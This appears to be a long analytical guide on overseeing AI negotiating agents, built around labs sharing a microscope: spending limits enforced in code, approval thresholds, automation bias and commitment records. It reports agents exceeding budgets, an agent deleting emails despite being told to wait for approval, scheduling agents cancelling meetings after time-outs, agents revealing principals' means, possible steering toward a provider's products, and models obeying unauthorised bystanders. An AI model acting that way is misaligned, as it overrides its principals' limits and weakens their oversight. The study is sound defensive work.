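Buyers exceeded their budgets at rates ranging from 0.36 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o-mini's low rate may partly reflect how few deals it closed. Violations occurred only when the budget was below the retail price. Even OpenAI's o3, the strongest negotiator overall, exceeded its budget 2.73 percent of the time. Sellers also sold below cost in 0.31 to 7.91 percent of cases, depending on the model.

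Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes one failure in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. The agent had negotiated a discount, as instructed, but it had committed the buyer to $400 more than the budget.

Generous budgets caused a different problem. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, the seller raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. Even when they did not reveal their budgets, agents with high budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the most generous budget than at the tightest. Part of this gap may exist because a buyer with a tight budget can only close a deal at a large discount. Still, lab A would do well to give its agent a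 working limit of, say, 300 credits for an early session and keep the true limit of 400 elsewhere. An offer between the two could go to a person. This would mean more interruptions, and perhaps a lost session if nobody answers.

Unequal skill between the agents also cost the weaker side money, as in the book market. Compared with deals between two equally strong agents, a weak buyer facing a strong seller paid about 1 to 2 percent more, and a weak seller facing a strong buyer received 7 to 14 percent less.

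All nine models are now old, and newer ones may follow limits better, but the rate of violations would have to fall a lot. At 0.36 percent, agents that made 120 commitments a day would break a limit about three times a week.

### Which limits belong in code

A limit in an agent's instructions works only if the model follows it. The model reads the limit along with everything the other side writes, and a persistent opponent may persuade it to make an exception. The model may also fail to follow an instruction to wait for approval. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a security researcher at Meta who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but the agent deleted emails anyway.

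Ye and Tan therefore separate *soft* enforcement, which tells the agent how much of its budget is left and relies on its cooperation, from *hard* enforcement, in which a program outside the model stops it. They cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets of tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure use). They also describe a team whose two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody had set a stopping condition, and the bill reached $47,000 after eleven days.

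Code should enforce any limit that a program can check from the final agreement or a running count. These limits cover the price, the total spent, the number of sessions and operator hours, the kind of commitment, the expiry date and the number of rounds. The fixed forms at the microscope make this easy. Lab A can put a small program between its agent and the booking system to check each form against the mandate and refuse to submit any that breaks it. A program that compared 900 with 500 would have stopped the iPhone purchase. The agent must have no other way to book, so the lab should give its booking password only to the checking program.

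Hard limits may lead agents to complete fewer tasks. Ye and Tan gave agents 70 programming problems, once with a token budget and at most three attempts, and once with no token budget and up to six attempts. The agents with the token budget used 90 percent fewer tokens but solved 53 percent of the problems, compared with 60 percent for those without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if some problems needed a fourth attempt.

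Other parts of the mandate have to stay in the instructions, because no simple program can tell whether a swap serves the lab's first goal or whether a friendly remark amounts to a promise. A filter can only partly protect secrets. It can stop the agent from typing "400", but the agent can still reveal how much the lab needs a deal by sounding desperate.

### How an agent's questions reveal its reserve value

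A seller can estimate a buyer's limit without seeing a number. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an agent shopped for headphones by talking to a seller's agent for up to four turns. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a maximum budget, one of six amounts between $50 and $500, and strict orders to keep it secret. In the other half, it had no figure, only a description of its principal, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive home system. The researchers had assigned each description one of the same six amounts.

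Another agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. When the buyer had a secret number, the estimate rose by only about $21 for every extra $100 in the true budget. When the buyer had a description, it rose by about $100. The average estimate was $510 for the audiophile's agent, which had an assigned limit of $500, and $222 for buyers with a secret budget of $500.

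The reader could make these estimates from the agent's shopping behaviour alone, without being told that the buyer was a student. When Alavi and Nozari deleted every reference to the buyer's job, possessions, way of life and finances from the conversations, the estimates still rose by $93 for every $100. The student's agent raised concerns about a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications and did not object to a price of $400.

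Alavi and Nozari conclude that no instruction to the agent can prevent this leak, because the agent reveals its principal's means just by representing that person well. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that. The agents with descriptions weren't told to hide anything, so nobody knows how well they would have concealed their principals' means if instructed to. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also filled every role, and it may be unusually good at recognizing its own stereotypes. The researchers assigned the "true" limits themselves, and no seller used an estimate to raise a price. The experiment does show that the information is available for a seller to use.

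The agents here kept their budgets secret more often than those in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where many buyers revealed theirs. The difference may be due to a newer model or to firmer wording, since "unless necessary" lets an agent decide that revealing its budget is necessary.

Project Swap suggests telling the agent more, while the headphone experiment suggests telling it less. Splitting the work is one way to do both. Alavi and Nozari suggest an intermediary that turns the description into a generic request before anything reaches the seller. Lab A could have one agent that knows all about the samples and a second that negotiates, knowing only that it needs two sessions before Thursday at up to 300 credits each. The request for early sessions would still hint at urgency, but the second agent could not reveal the reason.

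Alavi and Nozari also propose varying the persona between sessions, or pooling many buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to a person. They tested none of these defences. Varying personas and pooling buyers would do little for the three labs that share the microscope, because they meet every week and know each other's work. If secrecy matters that much, the labs are better off sending sealed figures to a neutral program.

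### When an agent gives part of its budget to helpers

Lab A's agent may start two helpers, one to buy sessions and one to buy image processing. The agent has 1,000 credits and gives each helper a limit of 600. Together the helpers can spend 1,200, but every separate check passes because neither grant exceeds 1,000 and each helper stays within its limit.

The remedy is a conservation rule: the grants may not add up to more than the parent has left. A program can apply it one grant at a time:

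new grant ≤ total budget − credits spent − unspent credits already granted

Suppose A's agent has spent 250 credits and has 750 left. If it gives the first helper 450, the second can have at most 300. If the first helper finishes after spending 330, the other 120 go back to A's agent, which may grant them again. The program has to subtract each grant before it processes the next request, or two simultaneous requests could both draw on the same 750 credits.

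Ye and Tan state the rule for every kind of resource at once. If *B* is the total budget for a resource and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the amounts the agents use, then

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*

must hold separately for credits, for tokens and for anything else the contract limits. The contracts that a parent hands to its helpers must likewise add up to no more than its own. A helper that starts helpers of its own is under the same rule, so the total stays within *B* however long the chain becomes. Ye and Tan also recommend holding back 10 to 15 percent for coordination and surprises.

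In a test, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, and the grants never exceeded the parent's budget, which is unsurprising because a program did the subtraction. A more informative result was that an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. The monitor receives the token count for a call to the model only after the call ends, so one long call can overrun the limit. Credits are easier to control because the price is on the form before the booking is made.

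The ceiling of 400 credits per session, the expiry date, the secrets and the list of permitted commitments pass to each helper unchanged unless the parent tightens them. The parent must divide targets among the helpers, as it does money. If each helper is told to get two early sessions, lab A may end up with four.

### Divided loyalty

An agent can stay within a complete mandate and still favour someone other than the party it represents. Suppose the company that supplies lab A's agent also sells image processing. The agent might buy that company's service for 100 credits when the facility's own computer is free. The purchase is within budget and on the permitted list, so the checking program lets it through.

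Genasci Smith and colleagues see this conflict in Amazon's shopping agent. Its "Buy for Me" feature, now part of Alexa for Shopping, buys goods from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Amazon has reasons to keep shoppers in the app, collect data on what they buy from competitors and favour its advertisers, and it does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue from these incentives and don't document a case in which the agent steered anyone, though part of their point is that a shopper could hardly notice if it did.

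For the same reason they think disclosure is not enough, because a user rarely sees the options that the agent passed over. They propose a legal duty of loyalty, modelled on what a lawyer owes a client, with four obligations:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm them
- use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to more
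- get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services

The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy the agent, because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. Existing agency law probably doesn't impose this duty on them, so doing so would take new legislation or regulation. The AI AGENT Act, a bill by US senator Mark Warner that was still a discussion draft in August 2026, would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and forbid agents to benefit the provider at the user's expense. Even with a law, enforcement would be difficult because the harm to each user is usually small and hidden. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough and want companies to report serious incidents.

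They also recommend credentials that last for a single task and that the user can revoke immediately. An agent today often logs in as its user, so the other side can't tell when a request exceeds what the user authorised. A credential could identify the user, the company that runs the agent and what the agent may do. The microscope's booking system could then reject a promise that lab A's agent had no authority to make. The credential should list the permitted kinds of commitment but leave out the price ceilings, because including them would reveal the reserve values to the other labs.

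A provider may also want its agents to be fair to the other side. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while still reaching fair outcomes, and is working out norms for negotiations between models. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of its opponent. It has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much as signed payment mandates do for purchases. Fairness norms may leave everyone better off, since a user who buys in one deal may sell in another, but they can also cost a user money in a particular deal.

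Lab A can check for both kinds of divided loyalty before it chooses an agent. It can test agents from two providers with the same mandate against the same invented opponents, then compare what each buys, from whom and at what price. If only one agent keeps choosing its maker's image processing, the lab should ask why.

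## Deciding which agreements a person must approve

Lab A's mandate lists events that require the agent to refer a decision to a person, such as a request for secrets. Most deals involve no such event, so the lab must also decide how much can be at stake in an ordinary deal before a person reviews it, and whether the agent should wait for that person's answer.

### From approving every step to reviewing afterwards

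Engineers have ranked such arrangements since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT defined ten *levels of automation* in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the most often cited version, the person does everything at level 1, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer suggests options from which the person chooses. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts first and then reports to the person. It reports only if asked at level 8, only if it decides to at level 9, and not at all at level 10.

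The scale describes a single decision, and a negotiation contains many. Lab A therefore has two ways to use level 5:

| Arrangement | At the microscope | If nobody responds | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | A scientist clears each offer before the agent sends it | The talks stop | 5, for each offer |
| Approval of final terms | The agent bargains alone and the scientist approves the finished deal | The deal lapses | 5, for the deal only |
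| Veto within a time limit | The deal takes effect at 17:00 unless the scientist cancels it | The deal stands | 6 |
| Review afterwards | The deal takes effect at once and the scientist reads about it that evening | The deal stands | 7 |

Having a person approve every step prevents careless concessions partway through a negotiation, but that person must then make twenty decisions if there are twenty offers. Approving only the final terms is much less work, but it requires that nothing binds the lab before then. The facility's fixed forms ensure this.

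The other side has to wait while a person decides. If both labs need approval, the one that approves first could be bound to the agreement while the other looks for a better offer. The form should therefore have an expiry time and bind neither lab until both have approved.

A veto is useful only while cancelling would cause little disruption, and lab B may have booked an operator ten minutes after the agents agreed. Reviewing agreements afterwards can't recover a session that has already taken place, so it suits deals that are small or easy to undo.

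As with spending limits, software outside the agent should enforce the pause. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing such checkpoints into an application's specification.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a deal is wrong, *L* the loss it would then cause, *d* the chance that a reviewer notices, and *c* the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the lab still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses, *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, and also pays *c*. A review is worthwhile when

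*p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c* < *pL*, or more simply *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 2 percent of deals are wrong, the reviewer notices 70 percent of those, and a review takes four minutes of a person whose time costs $60 an hour, so *c* is $4. The break-even loss is

*L* = 4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7) ≈ $286.

*L* is the loss that a review could prevent, which can differ greatly from the price. If a credit is worth a dollar, paying 400 credits for a session worth 350 loses only $50. A processing job that costs 30 credits but overwrites the only copy of some images might cause a loss of thousands of dollars.

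The chance of a mistake also varies. For a routine swap with a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, the break-even loss rises to about $1,140. For an unusual deal with a 10 percent chance, it falls to $57. A lab can't estimate *p* well from only a hundred deals, because it might see no mistakes or five when the true rate is 2 percent.

Reviewers also reject some good deals. If the reviewer rejects one good deal in a hundred, and a good deal is worth $100 to the lab, each review costs about $1 more and the break-even loss rises to $356.

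A full review of the microscope's 120 daily commitments would take eight hours: four to read them and four to check them against the mandates and calendars. If only 20 of the commitments have more than $286 at stake, reviewing those takes 80 minutes. Suppose the other 100 have an average of $30 at stake. Reviewing them would cost $400 in staff time and prevent an expected loss of $42.

Each lab should approve its own deals because only the lab knows its reserve values. The facility manager can check what concerns the facility, such as whether an operator has enough rest between shifts.

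If the reviewers have only 40 minutes in total, they can review ten deals and should choose the ten with the highest *p* × *d* × *L*. The $4 figure then understates the cost of a review, because reviewing one deal means skipping another that was also worth checking.

### Small deals that add up

An agent that needs approval only for deals above $286 can make ten $100 deals without asking anyone. This may happen by chance, or because the other side has guessed the threshold and splits its offers to stay below it. A total budget enforced in code limits the total loss, but the agent could spend the whole budget before anyone reviews the deals.

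The remedy is a second threshold, on the total at stake in everything the agent has agreed to since a person last checked. Suppose a scientist can skim a list of 20 small deals in eight minutes, at a cost of $8. With the same *p* and *d* as before, the review breaks even when the deals on the list have $571 at stake in total, so a threshold of $600 would be reasonable. The 100 small commitments put $3,000 a day at stake, so they would trigger about five of these reviews, which would take 40 minutes. Adding the 80 minutes for the large deals brings the total to two hours.

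The reviewer may notice less when skimming the list than in a four-minute check, especially if only one deal is wrong. A misunderstanding that the agent has repeated in all 20 deals is easier to spot, and a per-deal threshold handles that kind of mistake worst.

The running total should include credits, operator hours, and anything the agent's helpers have promised. It should reset only after a person has reviewed the list. If it resets at midnight, the agent can commit just under $600 every day without a review.

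### Electric Elves and the unanswered question

The Electric Elves, the agents that rescheduled meetings at the University of Southern California, ran into several of these problems between about 2000 and 2002. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the agent, called Friday, that each researcher had. Friday judged whether its user would reach a meeting on time, could volunteer the user to give a presentation, and ordered lunch. A handheld computer with a GPS receiver helped it track the user's location.

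At first, Friday asked its user what to do in each situation and whether it should make that kind of decision alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which are sets of branching questions. One determined which action to take, and the other determined whether to ask the user. When the second tree's result was to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming.

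The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped at first, but round-the-clock use led to four embarrassing failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
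- A fourth volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The 50 postponements add up to about four hours, though no single one would have seemed worth asking the user about. The time-outs caused a different problem by forcing Friday to act in the cases it had learned to leave to its user.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time-out with *transfer-of-control strategies*, planned sequences of handing a decision over, taking it back and extending the deadline. For example, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. D stands for one change that relieves the time pressure, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. The agent estimates how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user is to answer by a given time, how much the delay would harm everyone else, and how much disruption extending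 the deadline would cause. It then picks the sequence with the highest expected value.

Suppose lab A's agent must answer an offer. The scientist's decision would be worth 100 credits on average, and the agent's own would be worth 60. The scientist has a 50% chance of replying within an hour. Waiting costs 5 credits on average if the reply comes in that hour, 10 if the agent gives up after the hour, and 80 if the hour passes without a reply and the agent waits until one comes. For 5 credits, the agent can buy a second hour, with no further waiting cost and another 50% chance of a reply.

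| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value in credits |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once (A) | 60 | 60 |
| Ask and keep waiting (H) | ½ × 95 + ½ × 20 | 57.5 |
| Ask, then decide after an hour (HA) | ½ × 95 + ½ × 50 | 72.5 |
| Ask, buy an hour, ask again, then decide (HDHA) | ½ × 95 + ½ × (80 − 15) | 80 |

Buying time is best here. But if the agent's own decision would lose 50 credits on average, the third strategy falls to 17.5 and the fourth to 52.5, and it's better to keep waiting. A veto with a time limit has the same weakness as the five-minute rule, because if nobody responds, the agent's decision stands however poor it is. Lab A should use such a veto only for the kinds of deal its agent usually gets right.

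The new Fridays ran for more than six months and made thousands of these choices, which Scerri and colleagues described as consistently sensible. Users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or require Friday to ask. The setting was more cooperative than a negotiation, since all the Fridays worked for one group and shared the goal of successful meetings. In a negotiation, lab B has no reason to grant lab A's agent another hour if it has a better offer.

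### Reviewers who approve too easily

A person who answers every request within seconds may not be checking anything, partly because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to miss problems that the software hasn't flagged or to follow its recommendation despite other evidence. Reliable software encourages this, according to a Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia. Over months, employees get used to checking rarely changing the outcome, yet they still have to step in and take the blame when the software fails.

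The number of requests also matters, because too many can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93 percent of these requests according to an earlier figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

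A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because even a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent of requests if 2 percent are bad. To measure *d*, someone has to plant bad requests and count how many the reviewer catches.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

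If *d* is 13.6 percent instead of 70 percent, the break-even loss for a four-minute review rises from $286 to about $1,470, and at 5 percent it is $4,000. But the testers probably spent only seconds on each request, and a ten-second glance costs 17 cents. By the same formula, a glance that catches 13.6 percent of mistakes would be worthwhile for any deal with more than about $61 at stake. However, the formula treats reviews as independent, but each extra glance tires the reviewer and makes the next bad deal easier to miss.

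A program did much better on the same commands, blocking 937. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Anthropic was arguing for turning this program on by default, and the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs. A scientist whose own samples will spoil may read more carefully. Even so, a lab that relies on a person to catch what its checking program misses should test whether the person can.

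People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval and 3 percent of single requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or a rejection may only mean that the user wants a change. But the gap is large, and it is a reason to show the scientist a finished deal rather than every offer.

By June 2026, 62 percent of users had skipped permission checks altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the program check all his coding but reviews each step himself when the work affects other teams. Every negotiated commitment affects another party, so under Kai's approach a person would have to review all 120 commitments made each day for the microscope. That is too many, so the labs also need the thresholds.

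People may also not have time to read everything the agents write. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, puts the weekly reading time at 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, where it exceeds the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and don't include time to check whether what the agents wrote is true.

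Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees use to set up and supervise agents rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

One engineer quoted by Hochstein complains that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they report a real emergency. At the microscope, a request for approval should include what is at stake, when the offer expires, what happens if nobody answers and which term is unusual, so that the scientist can decide which of five requests to open first. Each lab can also include among the requests a few bad deals that its checking program will block whatever the scientist answers. If the scientist catches 14 out of 20, *d* is probably between 0.5 and 0.85, which is accurate enough to set a threshold.

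### An agent that learns when to ask

The thresholds above set in advance when an agent must ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that instead learns when to do so. An existing agent proposes an action, and a layer of software around it chooses either to *play* (go ahead) or to *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the software asks and the person oversees, the person can replace the action or shut the agent down. In the other three combinations, the proposed action goes ahead.

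Their main guarantee is that if the agent does better by playing than by asking in some situation, the person does no worse. It depends on two assumptions. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. This means that there is one shared quantity, the potential Φ, and whenever either side changes its own behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The payoffs then have this form:

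agent's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's behaviour

person's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour

Suppose the agent stops asking in one situation and gains 3 points. The person's behaviour hasn't changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. The person's payoff therefore changes by 3 plus any change in its second term. The other assumption, *ask-burden*, is that this second term doesn't fall when the agent asks less. So the person gains at least 3 points. Ask-burden excludes people who benefit from being asked, such as a new manager who learns the job by answering the agent's questions.

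The proof relies almost entirely on its assumptions, so its practical value depends on whether a designer can make them true. The easiest way is to train both sides on the same reward, so that whatever helps one side also helps the other. The reward should include a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati also prove that if some combination of behaviour is completely safe, one of the safe combinations needs the least oversight, and neither side can improve on it alone without giving up safety.

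This reward leads to much the same rule as before. In one test, the penalty for an unsafe action was 50, and asking and overseeing each reduced the reward by 0.1. If later steps are ignored, asking is worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2 ÷ 50, or 0.4 percent.

That test used a simulated grid in which an agent had learned a route before the researchers put lava on that route. At first, about 15 percent of runs or steps went wrong. After training, none did, and the agent asked about 28 percent of the time. A second test used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One language model learned when to ask, and another, playing the human, learned when to oversee. After training, the first model asked at 99.4 percent of the risky steps and 3.9 percent of the safe ones.

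Both tests used a simulated overseer, not a real person, and it always prevented the harm when it stepped in. Its *d* was therefore 1, compared with 0.136 for Anthropic's testers. If overseers can miss things, there may be no completely safe combination, and the safety guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if the two sides' interests differ. Suppose each side's reward can differ from the shared one by up to *κ* per step, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on each step relative to the one before. If the agent gains by asking less, the person can lose up to 4*κ* ÷ (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and a difference of one credit per step, the person can lose up to 400 credits. The rewards could easily differ by one credit per step if the agent's provider profits from certain deals.

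The two-player game leaves out the other labs, so lab A's agent might learn exactly when its scientist wants to be asked and still harm lab B. Overman and Bayati suggest that the game could include more agents but leave this to future work. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes their second framework, in which pools of human or AI supervisors watch a model that its user did not build and doesn't fully trust.

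*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a later variant in which the agent and the person each know something the other doesn't. The agent learns what the person wants mainly from being overruled, which can happen only after it asks, so an agent that seldom asks learns little about what the person would have refused. Lab A should start a new agent with low thresholds and raise them as the scientist's refusals become rare, provided that planted bad deals show the scientist is still reading. The thresholds should stay in code, because in this game nobody can stop an agent that has wrongly learned not to ask.

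### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

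The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, a veto or a later review could be enough if it suits the risk. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

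These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

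Most negotiating agents fall outside both groups. Booking a microscope or negotiating over freight is not a high-risk use under the Act. An agent that negotiates over employees' shifts could be high-risk if it assigns work based on their behaviour or personal traits. If the three labs' agents started dividing the operators' hours in that way, the facility would need to check whether Article 14 applies.

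## Recording commitments so that they can be checked

A scientist reviewing the day's deals needs to know what the agent agreed to. The chat log is a poor record of this because the same words can be an offer, an acceptance or a passing remark. The computer scientist Munindar Singh explains in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that whether such words are binding depends on convention. A shop that quotes a price commits to selling at that price, but a stockbroker who quotes one to a trader is only giving information. A facility therefore has to specify which messages are binding, as the microscope's rule about matching forms does, and store the resulting commitments separately from the conversation.

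### The form of a commitment

Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, writes a commitment in four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor promises the creditor that it will bring about the result if the condition holds. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. If lab A promises lab B that it will give a visiting scientist a microscope session, the visitor benefits, but A owes the promise to B, and B can release A from it.

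When researchers began to study groups of agents in the 1980s, many tried to define commitments through the agents' shared beliefs and intentions. Singh objects that a commitment can exist whatever the agents believe or intend. Suppose B's agent promises an operator for Monday but sends none, and its private notes show that it never planned to. Under Singh's definition, B made a promise and broke it, and the facility manager can establish both without seeing the notes. If promising required an intention, B would have promised nothing. Singh's definition matters even more with language models, because nobody can reliably read a model's intentions. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019) similarly distinguish a commitment, which one agent owes another, from a goal, which an agent only wants to achieve.

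One objection is that neither people nor language models talk in four-part formulas. "We'll do our best to find you an operator if you can give us a decent slot next week" has a condition and a result, but no one can observe whether B did its best or agree on what counts as decent. A promise to keep a sample cold all week is also awkward, because it has no single moment of fulfilment. "Our operator is certified on this instrument" promises no action. Singh treats such statements as a different kind of commitment, in which the speaker is responsible for a claim being true.

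The labs can make vague terms precise, for instance by naming an operator and a day, or they can record that a term isn't binding. Either way, they lose some of the flexibility that made conversation attractive. That loss matters little for deals about sessions, credits and operator hours, but it is more serious for a deal about co-authorship. If a model translates the conversation into the form, it may also get the terms wrong, so both labs should approve the form itself.

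### One deal through every state

Lab A agrees to give lab B its Wednesday session for 300 credits, provided that B supplies an operator for A's run on Monday:

C(A, B, B has paid 300 credits and supplied an operator on Monday, A transfers its Wednesday session to B)

On Sunday evening A's agent submits these terms. Singh treats an offer as already a commitment, conditional on the other side accepting. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a request as only a proposal until the other party accepts the same version of it. This version rule suits the microscope negotiation, because if A raises its price to 350 credits while B's acceptance of 300 is in transit, the versions differ and there is no deal.

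Here the forms match, so the commitment exists, but A doesn't owe the session yet. B pays on Monday at 8:00, which meets half the condition. B's operator then works from 9:00 to 11:00, which meets the rest. A now owes the session unconditionally. Singh calls the commitment *detached* and writes it as C(A, B, T, session), where T stands for "true". On Tuesday A transfers the booking, which fulfills the commitment.

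The deal could also have gone differently:

| What happens | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| A transfers the session before the operator arrives | Fulfilled, because the order doesn't matter |
| B doesn't pay, or the operator doesn't come | Expired; A owes nothing |
| B does its part, but A doesn't transfer the session by the deadline | Violated |
| A withdraws before B has met the condition | Cancelled |
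| A withdraws after B has met the condition | Cancelled, which counts as a violation |
| B no longer wants the session and says so | Released; nobody is at fault |
| Lab C takes over A's promise | Delegated; C is the new debtor |
| B passes its claim to the visitor | Assigned; the visitor is the new creditor |
| A breakdown puts the deal on hold | Pending, until someone reactivates it |

The pending state comes from the diagram in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*. When A delegates a promise to C, the record should also specify whether A must still provide a session if C fails to.

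Writing the deal out exposes two defects that the agents might have missed in conversation. If B pays and its operator then falls ill, the commitment expires and A keeps both the session and the 300 credits. The deal needs another commitment:

C(A, B, B has paid but no operator has come by Monday noon, A returns the 300 credits)

The other defect is that only A has promised anything, so B can decide not to pay without violating a commitment. B could also promise to pay and send the operator if A transfers the session. But then each lab can wait for the other, and if neither acts, both commitments expire with no violation. One of the labs has to promise unconditionally, or the facility has to hold the session and the credits until the operator has finished.

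### Who may release a promise

Even a complete message log can leave an agent confused about which promises it still has to keep. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this with six language models acting as an assistant in a company's group chat. A colleague (the creditor) asked the assistant to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final, and the assistant promised to do it. Someone then called the task off. Only the creditor, a person the creditor had named, or someone authorised by the operator's policy could release the assistant from its promise, so a manager could not do so by rank alone.

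The smaller models tended to keep promises they no longer owed. After the creditor cancelled a promise directly, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69 percent of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later when the promise's condition came true. Larger models instead dropped promises they still owed. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89 percent of runs when an unauthorised colleague cancelled the promise directly, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83 percent. Some of this was forgetting, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31 percent of the promises that nobody had cancelled.

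The models also had trouble when messages came from someone other than the creditor. When a colleague reported that the creditor had cancelled, four of the models checked with the creditor in at most 10 percent of runs. When the creditor had cancelled but a bystander told the assistant to go ahead anyway, every model except gpt-6.1-sol obeyed the bystander in at least two-thirds of runs.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise made the larger models ask the creditor instead of dropping the promise. The smaller models still acted on cancelled promises because they had lost track of the cancellations, and a policy can't supply that missing information. A ledger in which the agent recorded its own promises eliminated this error in four of the five models tested with it. gpt-6-luna's accuracy was 49 percent with the policy alone and 83 percent with both the policy and the ledger.

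These were scripted chats inside one team, and nobody was trying to trick the assistant, as rival labs might. If someone writes to A's agent that "B doesn't need Wednesday any more", the agent should look up who is allowed to release the promise and ask that person. The booking system should keep the ledger, because an agent that loses track of a cancellation may also fail to record it.

### What the record should contain

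For the Wednesday session, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and version | Commitment 57, version 1 |
| Parties | Debtor: lab A. Creditor: lab B. The identifiers of both agents |
| Authority relied on | The version of each lab's mandate in force on Sunday, the result of each checking program, and any person's approval |
| Terms | The condition, the result, and a link to the refund promise |
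| Times | Offer Sunday 20:02, acceptance 20:03, operator due Monday 9:00, transfer due Tuesday 17:00 |
| Who may release it | Lab B's scientist, or the facility manager if the microscope breaks down |
| Dependencies | Processing job 61 needs images from this session |
| Evidence of fulfilment | The payment, the operator's login at the microscope, the changed booking |
| History | Every change of state, with its time and cause |

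The authority field refers to Sunday's mandate because A may have changed its mandate or replaced its agent by the time a dispute arises. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) also separates an agent's authority from what the parties owe each other. Existing obligations therefore remain if a lab withdraws its agent's authority, just as they do when the mandate expires.

The dependencies let the manager see who else is affected if A fails to deliver. In this case, whoever booked the processor for job 61 will have no images to process.

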